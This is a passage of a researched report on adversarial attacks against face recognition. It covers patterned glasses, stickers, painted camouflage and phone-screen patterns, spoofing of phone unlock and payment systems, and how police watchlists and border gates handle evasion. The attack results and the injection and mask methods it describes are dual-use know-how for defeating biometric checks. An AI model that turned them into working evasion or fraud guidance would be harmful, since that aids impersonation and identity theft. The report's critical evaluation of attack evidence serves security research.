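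Other proofs apply only to patches. PatchCleanser blanks out one region of the picture after another, with the regions chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of blanked regions, no patch up to the assumed size can change the final answer. This condition is hard to meet with faces. Eyeglass frames cover a small area but stretch across the face, so a rectangle large enough to hide them also hides both eyes. Liu and colleagues note that PatchCleanser is less effective against larger patches, and Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that face recognition research had made little use of certified defences.

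*Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026), which cites the 2016 glasses, replaces the search for the worst patch with a simpler problem whose solution gives a safe bound. Proofs of this kind cover digital changes within a defined area, but not shadows cast by the glasses or errors in alignment, so a certified matcher would still need tests with worn objects.

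### What a detector costs honest wearers

Operators also have to consider everyone who wears glasses or a mask for ordinary reasons. If h honest people with a covered face pass the camera for every attacker, and the detector wrongly flags a share f of them and catches a share d of attackers, then it turns away

(h × f) / d

honest people for each attack it stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office records 5,000 entries a day and faces one attack a month. About 30% of the people entering wear glasses, which makes 45,000 honest entries with glasses in 30 days. In a flu season, 60% wear masks, which makes 90,000.

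| Situation | Honest entries | Wrongly flagged | Attacks caught | Honest people turned away per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 45,000 | 1% | 90% | 500 |
| Glasses, more lenient setting | 45,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 75 |
| Glasses, attacker who knows the detector | 45,000 | 1% | 10% | 4,500 |
| Masks in a flu season | 90,000 | 1% | 90% | 1,000 |

The third row matters most because of the 2019 result, in which attackers who knew about the detector got nearly every attack past it. Against such attackers, the detector would raise false alarms at the same rate but catch almost no attacks.

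Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on how they are handled. At 15 a day, a receptionist could resolve them by asking people to take off their glasses, but an unattended door would lock out 15 employees a day. Some employees would also be affected more than others. Someone with boldly patterned frames would probably trigger the detector every morning, while a colleague with plain wire frames might never trigger it.

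## How much success survives in front of a working camera

Researchers tested most of these defences, and many of the attacks, on digital images. A simulation uses the exact colour of every pixel in the pattern. In a laboratory photograph, ink, skin, light and the lens also affect the image, and a deployed camera adds distance, compression and settings the attacker doesn't know. Few researchers have tested one pattern at all these stages, so most estimates of how much success attacks lose between stages come from comparing different patterns, people and matchers.

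### What weakens a pattern

The 2016 eyeglass frames avoided colours that a printer can't produce, but printing and photographing also distort the colours it can. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) printed a colour palette, photographed it, and trained a small neural network to predict how each digital colour would look in the photograph. Their attack, PadvFace, passes the digital image of a forehead sticker through this network before adding it to the wearer's picture, so the search uses the colours that ArcFace will receive.

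Three people each tested a sticker computed with the colour network and one computed without it. Their bare faces scored 0.90 on average against their reference photographs. The sticker without colour correction lowered this to 0.29, and the corrected one lowered it to 0.23. The correction reduced the score further for all three wearers, but it accounted for only about 8% of the total drop.

Facial expression could matter more than light. Three wearers tried stickers computed only from neutral faces in normal light. Switching between three light levels changed each wearer's mean score by at most 0.07. One wearer's sticker lowered the score by 0.43 with a neutral face, but by only 0.17 with an open mouth. A sticker computed from several expressions and light levels lowered that wearer's open-mouth score by 0.28.

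Curvature and size cause further errors. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), which describes a sticker attack called FaceAdv, explains that a program can only estimate how large a printed sticker will appear, because faces differ in size and turn in different directions. FaceAdv therefore resizes its stickers at random during the calculation. Stickers that followed the curve of a face exactly would have irregular outlines that are hard to cut.

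Distance limits how much of the pattern a camera can record. Suppose a camera's pictures are 1,920 pixels wide and cover an angle of 90 degrees. At two metres, a face 16 centimetres wide takes up 77 pixels. At ten metres it takes up 15, and a 13-centimetre sticker 12. Video compression then removes some of the remaining detail and usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness. These losses make impersonation harder but may help someone avoid recognition, because the camera also records less of the real face.

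Zheng and colleagues avoided most of these problems by keeping the camera 50 centimetres from the wearer. They moved it along a cross-shaped rail to film everyone at the same angles, up to five degrees to either side and two degrees up or down. This makes comparisons between stickers fair, but a ceiling camera films people walking below it at much steeper angles.

Ten people wore PadvFace and AdvHat stickers in this set-up. In dodging attacks, PadvFace lowered the mean similarity from 0.92 to 0.31, and AdvHat lowered it to 0.38. In impersonation attacks, PadvFace raised the mean similarity to the target from 0.09 to 0.30, and AdvHat raised it to 0.24. In AdvHat's original test, at least nine of ten wearers scored below 0.2, but none scored below 0.28 here. The higher scores may come from the changing camera angles, or from reference photographs taken in nearly the same conditions as the test.

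Like Komkov and Petiushko, the team reported similarities instead of success rates. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the similarity threshold, and AdvHat gives a range of 0.328 to 0.823 for ArcFace. Judged by mean scores, all ten PadvFace wearers would dodge at the strictest threshold, 0.823, but none would pass for their target. At the laxest, 0.328, between seven and nine would still dodge, and four or five would pass for their target.

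### The same patterns on screen and on skin

*Adversarial Camouflage*, posted in March 2026, gives the clearest measurement of how much success is lost in front of a working camera. It tests the same patterns in simulation, on generated images and on painted faces. The patterns are stripes or chevrons that a person can paint by hand. The program varies only their width, angle and colours, and no stripe may be narrower than a sixteenth of the picture.

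In the simulation, the program laid the pattern over parts of the face at 40% opacity and adjusted it to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person, using the 1,680 people in LFW with at least two photographs. The team ran this search ten times on each of four matchers and looked for patterns that also worked on the others. Some searches allowed any colour, while others allowed only colours close to a fixed reference set.

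Next, the team had GPT-5.2 paint the most promising patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Patterns painted this way follow the shape of the face better than a flat overlay does. As a control, the team had GPT-5.2 redraw the photographs without a pattern. Each of the ten matchers still recognised at least 98% of these, so redrawing alone had little effect on recognition.

Finally, three painters applied three of the patterns to 20 volunteers. The team took 1,120 photographs over two days, in five poses and at two distances. The table gives the mean accuracy in recognising photographs of the same person. The simulation column averages four matchers, and the other two columns average ten.

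| Pattern | Simulation | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Random pattern | not reported | 0.880 | 0.949 |
| Best pattern, chevrons in any colour | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.802 |
| Best stripes in the reference colours | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.828 |

The best pattern lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points on generated images but by only 19 on painted faces, about a quarter as much. A random pattern lowered it by 5 points on painted faces, so the computed design accounts for about 15 points of the drop.

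The chevrons' advantage over the stripes shrank from 43 points to less than 3, and the stripes worked slightly better on three of the ten matchers. The team argues that the simulation generally ranks patterns in the right order. It did separate the computed patterns from the random one, but it greatly exaggerated the difference between the two computed patterns.

Small painting errors probably explain little of the loss. When the team slightly varied the colours, widths and angles in simulation, accuracy changed by less than one point on seven matchers and by about four points on the other three. But these variations changed each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, and a painter's errors are likely to be larger.

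### When a score falls but the match survives

The photographs may explain more of the loss. The pictures in LFW come from different occasions, with different light and cameras. The team photographed each volunteer on one day, in consistent light and at high quality, so unpainted pictures of the same person matched very well.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a pattern lowers every score by 0.30. The score for two old news photographs would fall from 0.65 to 0.35, and the system would miss the match. The score for two pictures from the same day would fall from 0.85 to 0.55, and the system would still recognise the person. The pattern lowers both scores equally but counts as a success only in the first case.

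The painted patterns shifted the scores in this way, so they might do better against a watchlist that holds only an old photograph. The team set each matcher's threshold using the volunteers' unpainted pictures and gave no false match rate. An operator with a stricter threshold would miss more of the painted faces.

The 0.802 is also an average over single comparisons. FaceNet was the easiest matcher to fool, yet one version of it still recognised the wearer in 48.7% of comparisons with the best pattern. At that rate, if five comparisons were independent, a wearer would escape recognition in all five about 4% of the time.

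### Convolutional and transformer matchers

Seven of the ten matchers were convolutional networks, which build a description of a face from small neighbouring areas. The other three were transformers, which divide the picture into tiles and can relate distant tiles directly. With the best pattern on generated images, the convolutional matchers averaged 0.17 and the transformers 0.48. On painted faces, the averages were 0.75 and 0.93.

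The team concludes that transformers are significantly more robust, but the matchers also differed in their training data. The four matchers that did worst on faces painted with the best pattern were all convolutional. Two were versions of FaceNet, and the other two were trained on synthetic faces. Three other convolutional matchers and one transformer were trained on the same collection of real photographs, Glint360K. On painted faces, the three convolutional matchers averaged 0.908 and the transformer scored 0.907.

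The program had computed the chevrons on that same transformer, which may have put the transformer at a disadvantage. But the result was similar for the stripes, which the program had computed on one of the three convolutional networks. The figures were 0.917 for the convolutional matchers and 0.912 for the transformer. The painted faces therefore don't show that architecture alone makes a matcher more robust.

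### A pattern on a phone screen

Also in March 2026, Leonenkova and colleagues tested a commercial camera without access to its matcher. Their attack, DiPA, displays the pattern on a phone held near the mouth. A screen avoids the colour errors of printing and supplies its own light. The matchers used to compute the pattern accept only 112 by 112 pixel images, so the program optimises a larger pattern and shrinks it in each round by taking the median of neighbouring pixels.

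The team also tested three earlier methods on the same camera. They displayed all the patterns on the phone, including those from methods designed for cloth masks or uploaded photographs. Each rate comes from 125 trials with five volunteers.

| Method | Trials in which the camera failed to identify the wearer |
|---|---|
| DiPA with the smoothness term | 56% |
| DiPA without it | 48% |
| Adversarial Mask | 28% |
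| Sibling-Attack | 24% |
| FaceOff | 24% |

DiPA was about twice as effective as the earlier methods. However, the comparison favours DiPA, because Adversarial Mask normally covers the whole lower face and Sibling-Attack was designed for impersonation by changing an entire digital photograph.

The phone covers part of the face, so some failures might have happened without the adversarial pattern. Leonenkova and colleagues state that the camera still identified people who held up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but they don't say how many trials they ran. The earlier methods provide a rough check because they covered a similar area. Unless their patterns helped the camera, covering part of the face caused failures in at most about 24% of trials. The camera failed in 56% of trials with DiPA's better version, so the pattern accounts for at least about 32 percentage points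 of that.

Five people are also too few for a reliable estimate. If the 125 trials were independent, the margin of error around 56% would be about 9 points. But trials with the same person tend to have similar results. If we assume, for illustration, a plausible correlation of 0.3 between trials with the same person, the 125 trials would be about as informative as 15 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 25 points.

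Results from an online service poorly predicted results on the camera. On Face++, DiPA without the smoothness term left a mean similarity of 0.777, almost the same as Adversarial Mask's 0.784, but their success rates on the camera were 48% and 28%, respectively.

### Glasses and clothing on sale

Products sold in 2026 as protection from face recognition have had much less testing. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026), from a company that sells face matching software, describes a test by the research group IPVM in which infrared-blocking glasses defeated none of five video recognition systems and did no better than $25 sunglasses. Such glasses can affect infrared sensors. 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that a coated pair stopped Face ID from unlocking an iPhone, but that an ordinary daylight photograph would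 probably still produce a match. The clothing tests mostly used software that detects people, not faces. In Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, several garments kept a home security camera from reporting a human but failed against a program that tracks body poses. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (2026), a shirt hid Koebler from YOLO, a widely used object detector. Neither test checked whether a matcher could still recognise the wearer's uncovered face. According to TechSpot, the first public test of another clothing project, noRecognition, used a patterned car and a roadside camera. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, adds that a software update could undo any protection a test found.

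### Counting frames, people and passages

A review by researchers from Microsoft, Citizen Lab, Harvard and Swarthmore found that physical testing in academic studies was minimal, often an afterthought, and reported with few details about the people involved (Biometric Update, *Biometrics researchers play too fast and loose with flashy findings*).

A fair test reports the number of wearers separately from the number of photographs, because a thousand frames of three people show only three faces. It also reports how many sessions each person attended, since wearing the item again on another day introduces placement errors, new lighting and changes in the face that a single session misses. Finally, it measures the false match rate at the threshold used, preferably for people wearing similar items.

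The controls should include a bare face, the item used in the attack without a pattern, and the same item with a random pattern. For impersonation, researchers also need to name the targets in advance and report every attempt, since some targets are much easier to impersonate than others.

The report should also define a miss, because a system may compare every frame, choose the sharpest one, or wait for several matches before raising an alarm. In the corridor makeup test, ArcFace missed the wearers in about 99% of frames, but only 12 of the 20 people went unrecognised in every frame. The dodging rate would therefore be 60% for a system that acts on a single match. All 20 people evaded recognition under the researchers' rule, which required seven recognised frames.

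Researchers can't calculate how many wearers a system will identify from its per-frame recognition rate alone, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. In the cloth-mask test, the system recognised wearers of the computed mask in 5.72% of frames. If frames were independent, the seven matches within ten frames needed for identification would occur in fewer than one in a million sets of ten. The system nevertheless identified one of the 30 wearers, because the recognised frames came close together.

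## What is at stake in phones, payments, borders and policing

Patterned glasses would be much more useful to a thief with a stolen phone, who can test them in private, than to a man on a police watchlist, who gets no feedback unless they fail.

| Setting | What the attacker gains | Case | What stands in the way | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | Messages, email, photographs | Impersonation, verification | The phone's sensors, with nobody watching | A few more tries, then a PIN or passcode |
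| Paying in a shop | Goods charged to the victim | Impersonation; verification if the customer also enters a phone number, otherwise identification | The terminal's camera, and shop staff nearby | Another try, or another way to pay |
| Opening an account remotely | An account or loan in the victim's name | Impersonation, verification | Liveness software, and perhaps a reviewer later | Another try, or a check by staff |
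| Automated border gate | Entry under another identity | Impersonation, verification | The gate's camera and supervising officers | An officer inspects the traveller |
| Live police watchlist | Walking past unnoticed | Dodging, identification | A street camera and officers who check alerts | A stop, possibly an arrest |
| Police search of stored images | Remaining unnamed | Dodging, identification | The recorded footage and a human examiner | Investigators have a name to follow up |

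### Phones with and without depth sensing

Apple's Face ID maps the depth of a face with projected dots and takes an infrared image. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the phone compares both with the owner's stored data. A flat print has no depth to match. Other neural networks check for masks, and the phone normally unlocks only if the eyes are open and directed at it. Face ID is also designed to work with hats, glasses and makeup.

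Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock the phone below one in a million, or up to one in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The phone requires the passcode after five failed matches, so five random strangers would together have less than one chance in 200,000. These figures are for people who make no effort to resemble the owner, so they don't show how often a mask or a computed pattern would work.

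Android phones come from many manufacturers and use very different sensors. Google sorts their biometric unlocking into three classes, partly by the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts with a fake that unlock the phone. The table shows the requirements in the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security*.

| Class | Highest overall spoof acceptance rate | When the phone must ask for a PIN, pattern or password | Use by other apps |
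|---|---|---|---|
| 3, formerly "strong" | 7% | After at most 72 hours | Yes |
| 2, formerly "weak" | 20% | After at most 24 hours, and after 4 idle hours or 3 failures | Yes, but it cannot release an app's protected keys |
| 1, formerly "convenience" | 30% | As for Class 2 | No |

All three classes must keep false acceptances of random people to one in 50,000. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three strangers gets in is about 0.006%. If a phone only just met its class's limit on accepted fakes, the chance that at least one of three independent tries with a fake succeeds would be 49% in Class 2 and 66% in Class 1. Real tries are not independent, since a fake that fails once will often fail again, but the gap is still wide enough that a low false match rate is no evidence of resistance to attack.

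The limits are also averages over several kinds of fake. Even in Class 3, any single kind is allowed to succeed up to 40% of the time, although Google strongly recommends a maximum of 7%. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported that specialists criticized even 7% as too lenient for Class 3 and said the limit should be nearer 1%.

Testers look for the angle and lighting at which each fake works best, then enrol at least ten people and make at least ten attempts on each. Seven successes in the minimum 100 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%, so Google recommends far more attempts.

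The fakes are printed photographs, photographs and videos on screens, and 3D-printed masks, all of them copies of the owner's face. Google's procedure explicitly excludes computed patterns, so a phone can reach Class 3 without anyone testing it against adversarial glasses. Google explains that nobody has yet shown such patterns to work against systems that measure depth, but it considers this plausible in future and promises to revise the tests if it happens. The 3D-printed AT3D pieces have arguably done this already, because they unlocked phones with depth cameras, but they combine a computed pattern with a shape derived from the victim's face.

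A printed photograph of the owner is enough to fool many phones. It worked on 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that the British consumer group Which? has tested since October 2022. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* puts the failure rate at 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from a Dutch consumer association, whose testers fooled 92 of 133 phones still on sale. The two groups may have tested many of the same models, so their findings may not be independent.

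Manufacturers can also make face unlocking safer without depth sensing. Google's recent Pixel phones meet the Class 3 standard with an ordinary camera and better software, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the Which? test after the previous series failed. Most British banking apps refuse low-security face unlocking and ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead, as Speight explains. But a thief who gets past the lock screen can still read messages and email, and may be able to use the email account to reset other passwords.

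### Two demonstrations on phones

A week after the iPhone X went on sale in November 2017, the Vietnamese security company Bkav published a video of a mask unlocking one. The mask was a replica of the owner's face, not a computed pattern. Bkav (2017) said the mask cost about $150 and that getting the phone to accept it took nine or ten hours of work.

Reuters saw several demonstrations, and the mask appeared to work each time. But according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017), Bkav's vice president, Ngo Tuan Anh, declined to enrol a face from scratch and repeat the test because the angles had to be very specific and refining the mask could take up to nine hours. He also said the research had included numerous failures. Apple declined to comment.

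Face ID allows only five failed tries, so a thief who needed hours of adjustments would be locked out long before the mask worked. When asked about this, Bkav replied that it was proving a principle and that the limit would matter only in an actual attack. Face ID can also update its stored data when a near match is followed by the correct passcode. Bkav denied that the phone had adapted to the mask in this way, saying that it had never entered the passcode while making the mask.

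On 27 November Bkav announced a second mask, costing about $200, which unlocked a phone immediately after the owner had enrolled. That would answer the objection about time, but the evidence is the company's own video. Bkav published prices, photographs and some materials, but shared its ideas for practical attacks only with the manufacturer. It did not publish how many people or phones it tested, or how many attempts failed. It suggested that hidden cameras could capture an unsuspecting victim's measurements, but described no test of this. Bkav also made phones, so it was criticising a competitor.

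RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University, tested an attack much closer to the 2016 eyeglass frames. Its researchers used a photograph of the victim to compute a pattern for the eye area, and a tester wore the printed pattern on a pair of glasses. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reported that the glasses unlocked 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes. The 19 were Android models from China's five leading brands, from cheap ones to flagships, and the phone that stayed locked was an iPhone 11.

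The result is hard to interpret because Kang's short account does not include the number of wearers, victims or failed attempts. Fifteen minutes allows many tries, and a tester who knows the PIN, unlike a thief, can continue after a lockout. The account also describes no control. Some of the phones might have opened for a plain photograph, as most of those in the later consumer tests did. Others might have opened for a print of the victim's eyes without any computed changes, since pasted-in eyes sometimes worked in the digital tests of *RSTAM*. The iPhone's resistance is expected given its depth sensing, but only one iPhone was tested.

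### Payments and remote account opening

RealAI also tried the glasses on about a dozen apps. According to Kang, they passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and the testers opened a bank account online in somebody else's name. Fraudulent accounts are a greater threat to banks than unlocked phones. A fraudster can open an account at home on his own device, with no cashier to notice the glasses. Because the victim has no existing account to lock after a few failed attempts, the bank has to count attempts by device or identity document.

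Kneron, a San Diego AI company, ran the best-known tests in shops. Roberts (2019) reported in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* that the company's team used high-quality 3D masks to deceive AliPay and WeChat payment systems in Asian stores. The masks showed another person's face, so they tested liveness detection more than the matcher.

Accounts of the tests differ. *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* (Holmes, 2020) describes a printed mask and does not mention the high-quality 3D masks. EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay* reports Alipay's statement that it had asked Kneron for details and that Kneron had removed its video. Kneron's chief executive, Albert Liu, blamed companies for not adopting better technology of the kind Kneron sells. The tests are reasonable evidence that some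 terminals accepted a mask in 2019, but none of these accounts gives a success rate or the number of failed attempts. None of the masks carried a computed pattern.

Fraudsters can attack an app without wearing anything special. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's picture with a prepared video before it reaches the face recognition software. The video can show the victim's face blinking or turning on request. Printing errors, head angles and lighting don't affect the attack, and a better camera doesn't prevent it, because the software never receives the camera's picture.

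In 2021, Chinese state media reported that two people prosecuted in Shanghai had bought photographs and personal details, animated the faces, and used modified phones to feed the videos into a tax system's identity check. They used the false identities to issue fraudulent invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

Software flaws can make the face check even easier to avoid. Remote verification usually runs partly on the customer's phone and partly on a server, and an error in how the two communicate can undermine the check even when the matcher is accurate. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong examined 18 software kits that developers use to add face recognition to mobile apps, and found security flaws in 11 (CUHK (2023)). These flaws are not recorded frauds, but they show that computing, printing and wearing an adversarial pattern may be the hardest of several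 ways into the same app.

### Border gates

At an automated airport gate, an impostor with a borrowed or stolen passport has to match the portrait in the passport's chip while officers watch. If he fails, an officer compares his face with the document.

A failed attempt has much worse consequences at a border gate than on a phone. Even at the 78% success rate of the infrared glasses tested by Cohen and Sharif, a traveller would have to see an officer more than one time in five, with the pattern still on his face. Officers can also ask travellers to take off glasses and hats before they try the gate. A morphed passport photograph avoids these risks because the traveller arrives with nothing on his face.

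Kneron also tested airport equipment, but sources disagree about which kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Airport Facial Recognition System Fooled* reports that Kneron's researchers got through a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with a photograph on a phone screen, and used the same method to pay fares and board trains at several Chinese railway stations. Holmes reports that they used a printed mask at a Schiphol passport-control gate. A boarding terminal checks passengers for an airline, while passport control decides who may enter or leave the country. If Infosecurity Magazine's account is correct, the test provides little evidence about border security.

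In October 2010, a man in his twenties boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver in a silicone mask that made him look elderly. He took it off during the flight, and Canadian border officers detained him on arrival. The mask fooled staff who looked at him directly, but no face recognition system was involved. To fool one, the mask would have had to resemble a particular passport holder closely enough to produce a match, which is much harder.

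### Police watchlists and stored images

In live recognition, police point cameras at a street and search a watchlist for each face that passes. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reports that British forces have expanded the practice, with plans for permanent cameras on London's Oxford Street and deployments at Underground stations. The cameras record ordinary video of people who are not cooperating, so depth sensing and challenges such as asking someone to blink are of little use. An officer compares each alert with the person before deciding whether to stop them.

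In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised 89% of the watchlisted people who walked past. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, about one passer-by in 6,000 would trigger a false alert, and with 1,000 people, about one in 60,000. The force has since used 0.64. Both thresholds are on the supplier's own scale, so they can't be compared with the cosine thresholds in laboratory papers.

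Even at 0.60, about one wanted person in nine got past without any disguise, and the higher setting makes evasion easier but produces fewer false alerts. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. With so few cases the share is uncertain, but it is consistent with the studies Yaacov mentions, in which some systems misidentified Black and Asian people more often than white people.

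In a search of stored images, a false match can implicate someone who was never near the camera. If an offender wears a computed pattern that pushes his photograph down the ranked list of custody photographs, an innocent lookalike moves up. An examiner should reject the lookalike, but has to compare him with a partly covered face.

Police can also store a recording of someone wearing an adversarial pattern and search it again years later, using other frames and newer matchers. To keep working, a pattern computed against the matchers of 2026 would have to transfer to models that nobody has trained yet.

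Wearing a disguise may be an offence or lead to a search. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allows a uniformed officer to require someone to remove an item worn mainly to conceal their identity, if an inspector or more senior officer has authorised this for the area. Refusing is an offence. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, with exceptions such as health. These rules apply much more clearly to masks than to makeup or ordinary-looking glasses, so someone trying to avoid recognition has a legal as well as a practical reason to prefer something small.

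### No documented crime with a computed pattern

As of December 2026, no publicly documented crime appears to have involved an offender wearing a computed adversarial accessory. The phones and payment app that Wang and colleagues list as targets were attacked in experiments, as were RealAI's targets. The documented offences involve morphed photographs, injected video and replica masks.

One explanation is that criminals have easier methods. A printed photograph opened most of the phones in the consumer tests. Criminals can also inject a video to defeat a bank's face check, or apply for a passport with a morphed photo to cross a border. A computed pattern requires a surrogate model, some skill and a lot of testing, and it may still fail on the hidden matcher. RealAI described the core algorithm as difficult to develop, but warned that the attack would become much easier if somebody published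 the code.

The other explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed. A system that accepts an impersonator records a normal login by the victim. When someone notices the missing money, the bank may blame a stolen password, unless it has kept the picture and somebody looks at it. A person who dodges a watchlist leaves even less evidence, because the system raises no alert, and the Metropolitan Police's system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match.

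The first explanation is more convincing for impersonation. Victims complain about missing money, banks investigate, and some banks keep the pictures from their face checks, so a common method would probably have been discovered by now, as injected video was. For dodging, the absence of cases is hardly evidence. People who evade recognition don't report it, and a police force that missed a wanted man in patterned glasses would have no reason to go back and look for him.
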